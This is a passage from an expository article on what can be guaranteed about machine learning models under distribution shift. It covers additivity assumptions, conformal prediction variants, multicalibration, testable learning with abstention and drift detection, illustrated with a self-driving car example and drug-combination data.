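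The proof tracks the hull as it grows. Each draw that falls outside the current hull adds one direction, and until the hull contains half of all combinations, each draw has at least an even chance of falling outside it. Reaching half therefore takes at most about 166 draws on average. Markov's inequality multiplies this by ten to give 1,660, but it is a crude bound, and far fewer draws would probably be enough.

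Real data sets are not random draws, though, so training on many combinations does not guarantee that the hull contains the rest. Suppose two of the five attributes are the camera and the city, and five of the cameras were used only in five of the cities, while the other five cameras were used only in the other five cities. Training could then include 50,000 of the 100,000 combinations, but the hull would contain none of the other 50,000. Adding a single combination that pairs a camera from the first group with a city from the second would expand the hull to include all of them.

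These numbers are much lower than the coverage ordinary networks needed in the grid experiments. The theorem applies to a model with the additive structure built in, while an ordinary network can learn a function without that structure.

### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues also assumed additivity, but in the features that a network computes, and arrived at a similar count. Under their assumption, called linear factorisation, the features of a red square are exactly a "red" part plus a "square" part, and likewise for every other combination. For two attributes with n values each, they proved that two training combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier built from 20 combinations classifies the other 80 correctly.

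Building it starts with averaging the features of the images in each training cell and subtracting the overall average. Each cell then gives an equation such as "red part + square part = known list of numbers". Solving the 2n equations gives the 2n unknown parts, one for each colour and shape. Adding a colour part to a shape part gives the features of that combination, even if it was absent from training. The classifier can then separate the two parts, as long as the parts point in sufficiently different directions. The proof also requires that all training cells contain the same number of images and that unlabelled properties such as position vary in the same way in each cell.

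The published proof treats the 2n equations as independent, but one of them is redundant. Adding the same list of numbers to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves all the sums unchanged. Another result in the paper can repair the proof by showing that the centred parts for each attribute add up to zero, which rules out such a shift. The redundancy also explains why the count is so close to that of Mahajan and colleagues, whose hull needs 2n − 1 well-chosen cells on the same grid.

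The result also depends on which two combinations each value appears in. The proof uses a ring, in which the first colour appears with the first and second shapes, the second colour with the second and third, and so on until the last colour appears with the last and first shapes. If red and blue instead appeared only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars, each value would still appear in two combinations, but the data would form two separate blocks and would not determine the features of a green square.

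In practice, additive features are the harder requirement to meet. In the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained on over 75% of combinations, the sum of the parts explained more than 80% of the variation in the features, but the proposition requires it to explain all of the variation. The proposition shows how little data the final classifier needs once a network has additive features, but not that a network trained on two combinations per value will acquire them.

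A network pretrained on other data might already have them. Uselis and colleagues tested this by calculating the parts from two combinations per value and using them to classify the remaining combinations. None of the pretrained networks was perfect. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, they all named the colour almost perfectly but did worse on shape.

### When attributes interact

Drug combinations offer a direct test of additivity, because researchers have measured many drugs both alone and in pairs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) trained several models only on single-drug experiments, then tested their predictions of how well cells survive combinations. The table shows the mean squared error for two collections, in units where the single-drug responses have a variance of 1.

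| Model | O'Neil (38 drugs) | ALMANAC (101 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive neural network | 1.675 | 0.731 |
| DExtrI, which allows interactions | 1.045 | 0.820 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.519 | 0.807 |

The additive model was the best of the three on ALMANAC but clearly worse than DExtrI on O'Neil. Even the best predictions were poor, with a typical error of almost one standard deviation or more. The researchers needed the results for the combinations to tell which assumption suited which collection, and could not have told from single-drug data alone.

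DExtrI, the researchers' method, can predict some interactions from single-drug data because it uses the spread of the responses as well as their average. For example, if each of two drugs alone doubles both the average response and its spread across patients, the data fit a model in which the drug effects and the random variation all multiply, so the two drugs together would quadruple the response.

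But another model fits the single-drug data just as well, including the spread. In that model, the drug effects add up before the random variation multiplies them, and both drugs together only triple the response. DExtrI rules out this second model by assuming that the doses and the random variation enter each interaction through a single weighted sum.

Šola and colleagues proved that under this and several other strong conditions, single-drug data determine the response to every combination of the tested doses. They also describe cases where the conditions fail and two models agree on all the training data but disagree about which drugs interact. Their neural-network version doesn't enforce all the conditions, so the proof doesn't cover its results on real drugs. Allowing interactions replaces additivity with another assumption that single-drug data also cannot fully test.

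### Can anyone check the assumption?

A developer can test additivity on the combinations they have data for. If additivity holds on a ten-by-ten grid, 19 well-linked cells determine all the others. A training set of 30 linked cells therefore has 11 to spare, which allows 11 independent checks. The developer can leave out a spare cell, predict it from the rest, and compare the prediction with the data. A minimal training set of 19 cells allows no such checks because all 19 are needed to make the predictions.

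If the data fail these checks, the additivity assumption is wrong. Passing them makes additivity more plausible for the unobserved combinations but does not prove it, because an interaction can be zero in every observed cell and large in a missing one. For example, two drugs may each have additive effects when paired with any of twenty other drugs and still be toxic together.

A missing label can also invalidate the guarantee, which assumes that the images within each labelled group have the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose most photos of waterbirds on land are taken at dusk, and most photos of the other groups in full daylight. If nobody labelled the light, a model that adds a term for the bird to a term for the background will predict how waterbirds on land look in daylight. Its terms could be correct for daylight images and still give poor predictions for the dusk photos.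 Mahajan and colleagues suggest inferring the missing attributes first, as others have done for subpopulation shifts, but leave this to future work.

Someone who knows the subject can sometimes tell where additivity is likely to fail. In the car example, headlights produce strong glare on a wet road at night. Photographs of dry nights and wet days contain almost none of this glare, so a model that adds "night" to "wet" has little chance to learn what it looks like. An engineer could foresee this problem without any photographs of wet nights, but would need them to find out how many errors it causes.

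## What can be guaranteed for a subgroup or a shifted population?

Some proofs assume that the effects of attributes such as night and rain add up. An engineer who doubts this can use other guarantees, which make no assumption about how attributes combine. These start from a trained model and its measured errors, and limit how large its error can be on a group that was rare in its data or on a population that mixes the groups differently. Some also replace the model's single answer with a set of possible answers, which is larger when the prediction is more uncertain.

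### The old error plus a distance

The simplest guarantee has the form

error after the shift ≤ error before the shift + distance between the distributions.

One distance that works is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If each input has one correct answer that never changes, a model gets the same set of inputs wrong under both distributions, so its error rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance.

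In the car example, the model's error rate was 1.5% on the test data and 13.5% in a rainy northern winter. The largest difference between the two is in the share of dry days, which falls from 70% to 30%, so the distance is 40 points. The upper bound on the winter error rate is therefore 41.5%, about three times the actual rate.

The bound is often useless for images. If a new camera adds a faint tint to every photograph, the probability of the set of tinted images goes from 0 to 1, so the distance is 100 points even if the tint doesn't affect the model's answers.

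Shai Ben-David and colleagues proposed a smaller distance in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Their bound covers every model h in a chosen class, such as all the models that one network can become with different parameters:

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ.

Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. D is the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. λ is the lowest sum of error on the old inputs and error on the new ones that any single model in the class achieves.

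Let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on the new data than on the old. On the old data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

A team can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, which are cheap to collect. Estimating λ requires labels from the new conditions, and without them the team has to assume that λ is small. That assumption can be false when the correct answers change. If two definitions of sepsis disagree about one patient in ten, λ is at least 10%, whatever model the team uses.

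D is most useful for simple models. A large network can represent two models that agree on every old photograph and disagree on every tinted one, so D is again close to 1. The bound also covers the worst model that fits the description, while a developer wants to know about one particular model.

### Counting rare examples more

A distance ignores where the model makes its errors. A team that knows how common each group will be in use can estimate the new error rate directly, by importance weighting. Each test example gets the weight

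w(z) = q(z) / p(z),

where q(z) is the share of its group z in use and p(z) is the share in the test data. The team multiplies each error by its weight and averages the results. The estimate is right on average if the relation between input and label stays the same and the images within each group keep the same distribution.

In the car example, a dry day has a weight of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and a wet night 0.20/0.001, or 200. A test set of 10,000 photographs contains about ten wet nights. Each one the model gets wrong adds two percentage points to the estimated error rate.

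Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for how much information such a sample holds. The effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

It equals n when all the weights are the same and falls when a few dominate. For the 10,000 photographs it is about 243.

Even 243 is too high for this model, because almost 90% of its winter errors fall on wet nights, where the weight is largest. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, the same precision the team would get by labelling 49 randomly chosen winter photographs.

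If the developers had no photographs of wet nights, the weight would be 0.20 divided by zero, and they would have no examples to apply it to. An average over the other three groups would leave out a fifth of the winter driving. Importance weighting works only if every kind of input that occurs in use has some probability of occurring in the old data.

### Sets of answers with a promised coverage

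Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, turns a model's single answer into a set of answers. Its coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct one. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the developers choose a coverage such as 90% and then take four steps:

1. They train the model on one part of the data and set aside n other examples for calibration.
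2. They give each calibration example a score that is high when the model did badly on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, they return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration photographs, the threshold is the 900th score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new photograph contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives 70% to "pedestrian", 20% to "cyclist" and less than 10% to every other label, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

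The guarantee holds if the new photograph comes from the same distribution as the calibration photographs, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The set contains the correct label if the new score is among the lowest 900, which happens 90% of the time, or slightly more if there are ties.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) emphasise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this guarantee holds for any model, distribution and sample size. A poor model meets it by returning large prediction sets. But the developers must fix the model and the score before calibrating. If they try two models and keep the one with the smaller error on the calibration data, the guarantee no longer applies.

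The promised 90% is an average over all inputs, known as marginal coverage. In the car example, wet nights make up 0.1% of the calibration data. The sets could miss the correct label on every wet night and still reach 90% overall by covering 90.1% of the other photographs. Any group that makes up 10% or less of the inputs could likewise have zero coverage.

In winter, when a fifth of driving takes place on wet nights, overall coverage would then fall to 72%. The guarantee would still be true, because it applies only to the distribution that produced the calibration data.

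### Why no method can cover every input

Ideally, a method would guarantee 90% coverage separately for each possible input, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when the inputs are continuous, meaning that no exact value has a positive probability. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues later studied weaker versions of the guarantee, and Tibshirani and colleagues report that most of these are also impossible for any useful method to provide.

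Suppose a method gives this guarantee, and a team uses it to predict the distance to the nearest object from a sensor reading. For any reading x and any absurd distance, such as 5,000 metres, we can change the distribution very slightly so that one time in a billion the reading is exactly x and the true distance is 5,000 metres.

Because x had no chance of occurring under the original distribution, its answer under the changed one is always 5,000 metres. The method therefore has to include 5,000 metres in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 10,000 examples has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the planted case, so the method almost always receives data that could equally have come from the original distribution. It therefore has to include 5,000 metres almost as often under the original distribution.

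The planted case can be as rare as we like, and the argument works for every reading and every answer. The method must therefore include each possible answer at least 90% of the time, so its sets have infinite length with probability at least 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a trivial rule does just as well by ignoring the data and returning all possible answers 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

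The theorem applies to every continuous distribution, including smooth and simple ones. A method that guarantees coverage in the difficult cases must also return useless sets in the easy ones, because nobody can tell from the data which case applies. Digital photographs are not strictly continuous, but the same photograph almost never occurs twice, so nobody can collect enough copies of each to calibrate on.

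### Coverage for listed groups

The theorem does not apply if a team asks for coverage only on groups large enough to appear repeatedly in the data. The team lists the groups in advance and calibrates separately on each, so that wet nights, for example, have their own threshold. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees 90% coverage for each group on the list.

The method needs at least nine examples per group for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%. With nine examples and 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the largest score. With eight examples, the position is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to nine. There is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible label.

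A random calibration set of 10,000 photographs would contain about ten taken on wet nights, but about one time in three it would contain fewer than nine. In that case, the system would list every possible label for every wet-night photograph.

With nine examples, a group's actual coverage can also be well below the promised 90%, which is an average over the calibration sets that the team might have collected. The next table gives the chance that actual coverage is below 80%. The figures follow from a result in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book for the exact distribution of coverage when examples are independent and no scores are tied.

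| Calibration examples in the group | Threshold for 90% coverage | Chance that actual coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest score | 13% |
| 19 | 18th of 19 | 8% |
| 49 | 45th of 49 | 2% |
| 99 | 90th of 99 | 0.3% |

Each group has its own threshold, so the team can collect these examples separately for each group and does not need a random sample of all driving.

Coverage by group also protects against a subpopulation shift. If every group has at least 90% coverage, so does any mixture of the groups, and the team doesn't need to know the mixture in advance. This holds only if the distribution within each group stays the same. For example, calibrating on wet nights in a well-lit city gives no guarantee for wet nights on unlit country roads.

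When the car is in use, the system also has to recognise which group the current input belongs to, so that it can choose the right threshold. Groups defined by the correct label, such as "all pedestrians", avoid this problem because the method tests each possible label against that label's own threshold and outputs every label that passes. A label with too few calibration examples always passes.

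Guaranteeing coverage for each group requires larger sets in the groups where the model does badly. The car's model is only 40% accurate on wet nights, so a single answer can't give 90% coverage there. Some sets must contain several objects, and a planner that has to allow for a pedestrian, a post and a shadow will brake more often. If a group is absent from the calibration data, the method returns every label, which includes the correct answer but gives the planner no useful information.

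A team that doesn't want to list its groups can raise the overall coverage target instead. If overall coverage is 98%, any group that makes up at least 20% of the data has coverage of at least 90%, because even if every miss fell in a group of that size, the misses would be only a tenth of the group. To guarantee the same 90% for wet nights, which are 0.1% of the data, the overall target would have to be 99.99%. That takes at least 9,999 calibration examples, and the prediction sets would be large for every group.

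### Coverage under a known shift

Tibshirani and colleagues combined conformal prediction with importance weights. Their method gives each calibration score a weight w(x), the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability in the calibration data. The new input has no score yet, so the method assigns its weight to a score of infinity. The threshold is the score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total.

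Weighted conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage in the new population if three conditions hold. The relation between input and label must not change, every input that occurs in use must have been possible in the old population, and the team must know the weights that make the old inputs match the new population.

The researchers tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, repeating the experiment 5,000 times with different random splits. They simulated a shift by drawing some test cases more often than others.

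| Method | Test data | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

The researchers estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which needs no labels from the new population. The theorem does not cover estimated weights, and the good result comes from data with only five input variables. Weights are much harder to estimate for photographs. The classifier may separate old from new perfectly, as it would with the tinted images, and the estimated weights are then zero or infinite.

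Weighting makes coverage less predictable. Coverage varied more between splits under the shift than without one, entirely because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The weighted intervals were also longer than unweighted intervals calibrated with the same effective sample size. The researchers expected this because they had fitted the underlying model to the old population.

A large weight can also make the set useless. Suppose the car team calibrates on 1,000 photographs, one of which shows a wet night. The weights add up to about 1,000, and a new photograph of a wet night adds a weight of 200 at an infinite score. That is 17% of the total, so the finite scores hold only 83% of the weight. This is less than the 90% needed for a finite threshold, so the set contains every label. With 10,000 calibration photographs, the new photograph has only 2% of the weight and the threshold is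 finite.

The guarantee is still for average coverage, now over the winter population. Coverage could be 50% on wet nights and 100% otherwise. If the team wants 90% coverage on wet nights, it has to list them as a group.

### A promise about the calibration set in hand

All these averages include calibration sets that the team never drew. When calibration and test data come from the same distribution, actual coverage falls below the target for about half of all large calibration sets, as Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. A buyer might prefer a promise such as "with 95% confidence, this system's coverage is at least 90%".

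*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for a shifted population. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) One of its motivating cases is a car trained on day and night images that then operates only at night. The method keeps each calibration example with probability w/b, where w is the example's weight and b is the largest weight. The kept examples are a random sample from the new population, so an ordinary binomial calculation applies to them.

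In the car example, b is 200, and about 50 of the 10,000 photographs remain. They have the winter proportions, with about 15 dry days and all ten wet nights. To guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence from 50 examples, the team has to choose a threshold that misses the correct label on at most one of them. The sets must therefore cover 98% of these examples, which makes them larger than sets that cover only 90%.

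Park and colleagues also allow for uncertain weights. If the team has a range for each weight, the method uses the worst case within those ranges. On nine shifts built from two image collections, DomainNet and ImageNet, it stayed within its error limit every time, while the existing methods they compared it with did not.

Discarding most of the data is wasteful, and because the discarding is random, two analysts with the same photographs can get different sets. Pournaderi proved a similar guarantee for a weighted threshold that keeps all the examples. In his running example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1.05% of the test population, which gives it a weight of about 21. Park and colleagues' method would keep one calibration example in 21. Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight over the 5% of the test population with the highest weights, because the guarantee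 allows a 5% miss rate. That average is 5.2, so the calibration set is equivalent to about four times as many examples as Park and colleagues' method would keep.

The gain comes from weaker protection for the subgroup, which is so small that a guarantee of 95% coverage can hold even if every case in it is missed. The team therefore needs less evidence about it. The gain disappears on the car's winter population, where wet nights make up 20% of the driving and the guarantee allows 10% of cases to be missed. The average weight over the worst 10% is 200, so the 10,000 photographs again provide about as much evidence as 50 would.

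Pournaderi also proved a limit on every method of setting a threshold. For some distributions of the scores, the coverage varies at least as much as it would with a calibration set of size n divided by the average squared weight, up to a constant factor. In the car example, the average squared weight is 41, which again gives an effective sample size of 243. A better statistical method can bring the team closer to the precision of a sample that size, but the team can only increase the effective sample size much by collecting more photographs of wet nights.

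### Coverage over a chosen class of shifts

Group lists and known shifts are special cases of one idea, which Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) set out in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. Let c be 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it does not. Exact 90% coverage at every input is the same as the condition

average of f(x) × (c − 0.9) = 0 for every function f.

The impossibility theorem rules this out for the class of all functions, so Gibbs and colleagues let the user choose a smaller class. If f is constant, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 on wet nights and 0 elsewhere, the condition is coverage on wet nights. If f is the weight function of a covariate shift, the condition is coverage after that shift. The method covers all the shifts in the chosen class at once, so the team doesn't have to know which one will occur.

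To do this, the method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input, fitted by quantile regression. For 90% coverage, the regression penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the threshold with the smallest total penalty leaves about a tenth of the scores above it. Fitting the threshold with the functions in the class extends this balance to examples weighted by any of those functions. Including the new input in the fit, with a guessed score, treats it like the calibration examples and makes the guarantee exact instead of approximate.

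Groups can now overlap, which Mondrian calibration does not allow, so a team could list "night", "wet" and "wet night" together. Listing only the first two would repeat the mistake of breaking the test score down by single features, because both groups could have 90% coverage even if wet nights had none. In the car's data, wet nights are only 1% of night photographs and 0.5% of wet ones.

The cost depends on the size of the group. For continuous scores, Gibbs and colleagues proved that the coverage of a group exceeds the target by at most

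(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of the group).

With four groups and 10,000 calibration examples, this is 0.4 percentage points for dry nights and 40 points for wet nights. Coverage can't exceed 100% anyway, so the 40-point limit rules nothing out, and the sets for wet nights may contain far more labels than necessary.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method by predicting violent crime rates in American communities. They calibrated it on 650 communities and aimed for 90% coverage under four shifts, towards communities with larger Black, White, Hispanic or Asian populations. Averaged over 200 random splits, their method reached the target under all four shifts, while split conformal prediction reached it only on average over all communities.

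The researchers had not asked for exact coverage under shifts in age or income. The method's estimates showed coverage below the target in older communities and above it in high-income communities. When a class of shifts is too rich for an exact guarantee, users can still see from such estimates where coverage will fall short.

In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) extended the idea to groups that can depend on the correct label as well as the input. An example may belong to a group with some probability, which helps when nobody recorded an attribute such as ethnicity but the data allow a rough guess at it. The method also covers some shifts in which the relation between input and label changes, as long as the change matches one of the listed functions.

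Their main method fits one regression and uses it for every new input, whereas Gibbs and colleagues update the regression for each input. In exchange, the coverage guarantee is only approximate. Coverage may be too low or too high by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the average number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. No method can improve on that rate in general. In the simulations of Gibbs and colleagues, an earlier method that also used a single regression fell well short of its target coverage when there were only 10 to 20 calibration examples for each function in the class.

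### Correct probabilities in every group

Some users need a probability instead of a set. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's risk is 10% or 30%. A model is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the disease, and likewise for other risk levels. Like marginal coverage, calibration is an average, so it can hide errors in opposite directions. For example, the model may overstate the risk for men and understate it for women.

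Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to prevent this. It requires the model to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only the average prediction in each group to be right. Suppose every woman in a group has a risk of 50%, but the model predicts 10% for half of them and 90% for the other half. The average prediction is correct, so the model is multiaccurate for that group, but it is far from multicalibrated. The coverage conditions of Gibbs and colleagues are a form of multiaccuracy, applied to thresholds instead of probabilities.

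The usual algorithm repairs an existing model. It looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance, moves those predictions to the observed average, and searches again. Each repair lowers the model's mean squared error by the share of cases it affects times the square of the correction. If every repair affects at least 1% of cases and moves their predictions by at least 5 percentage points, each lowers the error by at least 0.000025. The mean squared error of predicted probabilities is at most 1, so the algorithm stops after at most 40,000 repairs, and usually after far fewer.

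Multicalibration assumes that the distribution within each group will stay the same when the repaired model is used, and that the data contain enough cases for each combination of group and predicted value. With ten levels of risk, a group of 100 patients has about ten at each level, too few to distinguish a risk of 30% from one of 50%. If the model's predictions do not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones within a group, the repair moves them all towards the group's average. They are then calibrated but of little use for deciding whom to treat. If the data contain no patients from a group, the repair leaves the predictions for that group unchanged.

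## Can a system detect that its conditions no longer hold?

A coverage guarantee for wet nights holds only while wet nights resemble those in the calibration data, so someone has to check for changes. Because new inputs usually arrive without correct answers, the check has to use labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs.

A system that detects a problem can reject a whole batch, for example by declining to classify any scans from a new hospital. It can also abstain on individual inputs and answer the rest.

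### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined what a reliable batch check has to achieve. The algorithm receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the distribution in use. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. With high probability, it must keep two promises:

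- if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε (soundness);
- if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts (completeness).

The second promise rules out an algorithm that always rejects. Neither promise requires the algorithm to reject shifted data, so it may accept a large shift that does no harm.

The number of examples needed to test whether two distributions are identical can grow exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues instead check only what affects the classifier. Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, with training inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, which forms a round cloud centred on the origin.

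With two features, the boundary is a line. Suppose the training data determine its direction to within one degree either way. The plausible lines then form a double wedge, which researchers call the disagreement region. It covers 4 of the 360 degrees around the origin and so holds about 1.1% of the training distribution. Outside the wedge, all plausible lines give the same answer. The true line is one of them, so the classifier can be wrong only inside the wedge.

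The algorithm counts how many new inputs fall in this region. If 1% do, the error rate is at most 1% plus a margin for sampling, whatever the new distribution looks like. If 30% do, the algorithm rejects the batch.

More features make the region larger. With 100 features and the same one-degree uncertainty, it contains about 14% of the training distribution. An algorithm that guarantees at most 5% error would then reject even unshifted data until it had enough training examples to reduce that uncertainty.

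The method fails when the boundary may lie far from the origin. All the training examples may then have the same label, so they don't reveal the boundary's direction. For this case, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are the averages of single features, of products of two features, and so on up to products of k. If the moments match, few new inputs can lie far out in any direction, so giving every new input the majority label is safe. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 such averages for k = 2 and 4.6 million for k = 4.

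### What the proofs assume, and what they cost

In the basic version, one fixed rule is assumed to label both the old and the new inputs, and the rule belongs to a known class, such as linear classifiers. A change in the definition of sepsis breaks the assumption of a fixed rule, and unlabelled data cannot reveal the change because the patients' measurements stay the same.

If no model in the class fits both data sets perfectly, the error bound becomes a multiple of λ, plus ε. As in Ben-David's bound, λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model in the class achieves. A team can't estimate it without labels for the new data. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

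*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) finds the usual guarantee too loose when nothing has shifted, because it allows three times the lowest error in the class. If the best linear classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the accepted one may be wrong 30% of the time. The paper instead requires the chosen classifier to disagree with each candidate in the class on the new inputs at a rate no higher than that candidate's error on the training data plus ε. In the example, this lowers the limit from 30% to 20% plus ε.

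The guarantees hold for any distribution of new inputs, but they require strong assumptions about the distribution of the training inputs. The table gives running times for d features. "Uniform" means that each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| What the algorithm learns | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, boundary through the origin | Gaussian and similar shapes | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
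| Any linear classifier, labels fit perfectly | Gaussian | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Any linear classifier, labels may not fit | Gaussian or uniform | d to a power of order 1/ε², up to logarithms |
| Decision tree of size s | Uniform | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |
| Convex region | Gaussian | At least exponential in d |

For ε = 10%, 1/ε² is 100, so the third row is far from feasible even with a hundred features. For convex regions, ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about the square root of d, so certifying the result on new data is much harder than learning.

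Photographs are neither Gaussian nor uniform, so a developer would like to drop the assumption about training inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that without this assumption, the problem is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for linear classifiers. They also showed that this difficulty can be avoided for linear classifiers if the algorithm can obtain labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new data.

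### Abstaining on single inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for a system that can abstain on single inputs. Its framework is called PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. The algorithm outputs a classifier and a selector, which decides whether to answer each input. The guarantees are that the system will rarely answer a new input wrongly and will rarely reject an input from the training distribution.

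Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled data.
2. It searches for a rival model that agrees with the classifier on nearly all training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until no such rival is left.

If the classifier still made many mistakes on the accepted inputs, the true rule would be such a rival, so the search could not have ended. The proof assumes a procedure that always finds the best-fitting model in a class, but finding that model is computationally intractable even for very simple classes.

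Rejectron needs a whole batch of inputs to build its selector, which then accepts or rejects each input individually. The batch matters because a spammer who finds one misclassified image can send thousands of copies, and each copy looks ordinary while the cluster is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues also trained a model on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals.

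No method can set a fixed limit on the rejection rate in use, because sometimes a system should reject nearly everything. But that rate exceeds the rate on training data by at most the total variation distance between the training distribution and the distribution in use. In the car's northern winter, where that distance is 40 percentage points, a selector that rejects 1% of training photographs could reject up to 41% of the winter ones.

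The accuracy guarantee is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including those the system declines to answer. If a system abstains on 90% of inputs and gives wrong answers on 1% of all inputs, one in ten of its answers is wrong. Imperfect labels also weaken the guarantee. If the best model for both data sets is wrong on 1% of inputs, the rate of errors or rejections can be on the order of 10%, the square root of 1%.

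Abstention can also be used to build a batch test that tolerates some shift. The original definition guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical, and moment tests can reject a batch over a shift far smaller than ε. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) requires acceptance whenever the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most a tolerance θ.

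To build such a test, take a selector that rejects at most a share η of training inputs, with wrong answers on at most a share γ of new ones. A shift within the tolerance can raise rejections to η + θ at most, so the test rejects the batch only when the measured share exceeds this by more than a sampling margin ε. If it accepts, the classifier answers every input, including those the selector would have refused, and its error is at most

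γ + η + θ + ε.

With a tolerance of 5% and 1% for each of the other terms, that is 8%.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved a link in the opposite direction for algorithms that work with any training distribution. When a batch algorithm rejects, its decision reveals a little about how old inputs differ from new ones. Their construction uses this information repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions, and abstains in regions with almost no old inputs.

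The known algorithms are also getting faster. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduced the running time for one class of rules, those based on a quadratic formula in uniform ±1 features, from exponential to polynomial in the number of features. None of these results covers a deep network trained on photographs.

Even a sound selector can treat people unequally. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people would abstain more often on dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, or sometimes not using machine learning.

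### Comparing new data with old

Teams that run deep networks usually rely on statistical tests that give no guarantee about the networks' accuracy. A two-sample test measures the difference between old and new inputs and raises an alarm if a difference that large would be unlikely without a shift.

Such tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of dimensions. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing, using deliberately altered digits and small photographs. Testing the outputs of the already trained classifier worked best overall. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to each output separately. To limit false alarms, they divided the significance level by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction).

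Daily monitoring creates more chances for false alarms. A single test run daily at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Fourteen independent tests, one for each feature, would raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift. The population stability index (PSI), which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, raised alarms on these numbers of days:

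| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

Sampling noise alone can bring a drift measure close to its alarm threshold. For a feature divided into ten bins, 50 records give an average population stability index (PSI) of about 9/50, or 0.18, even when there is no drift, and the usual alarm threshold is 0.2.

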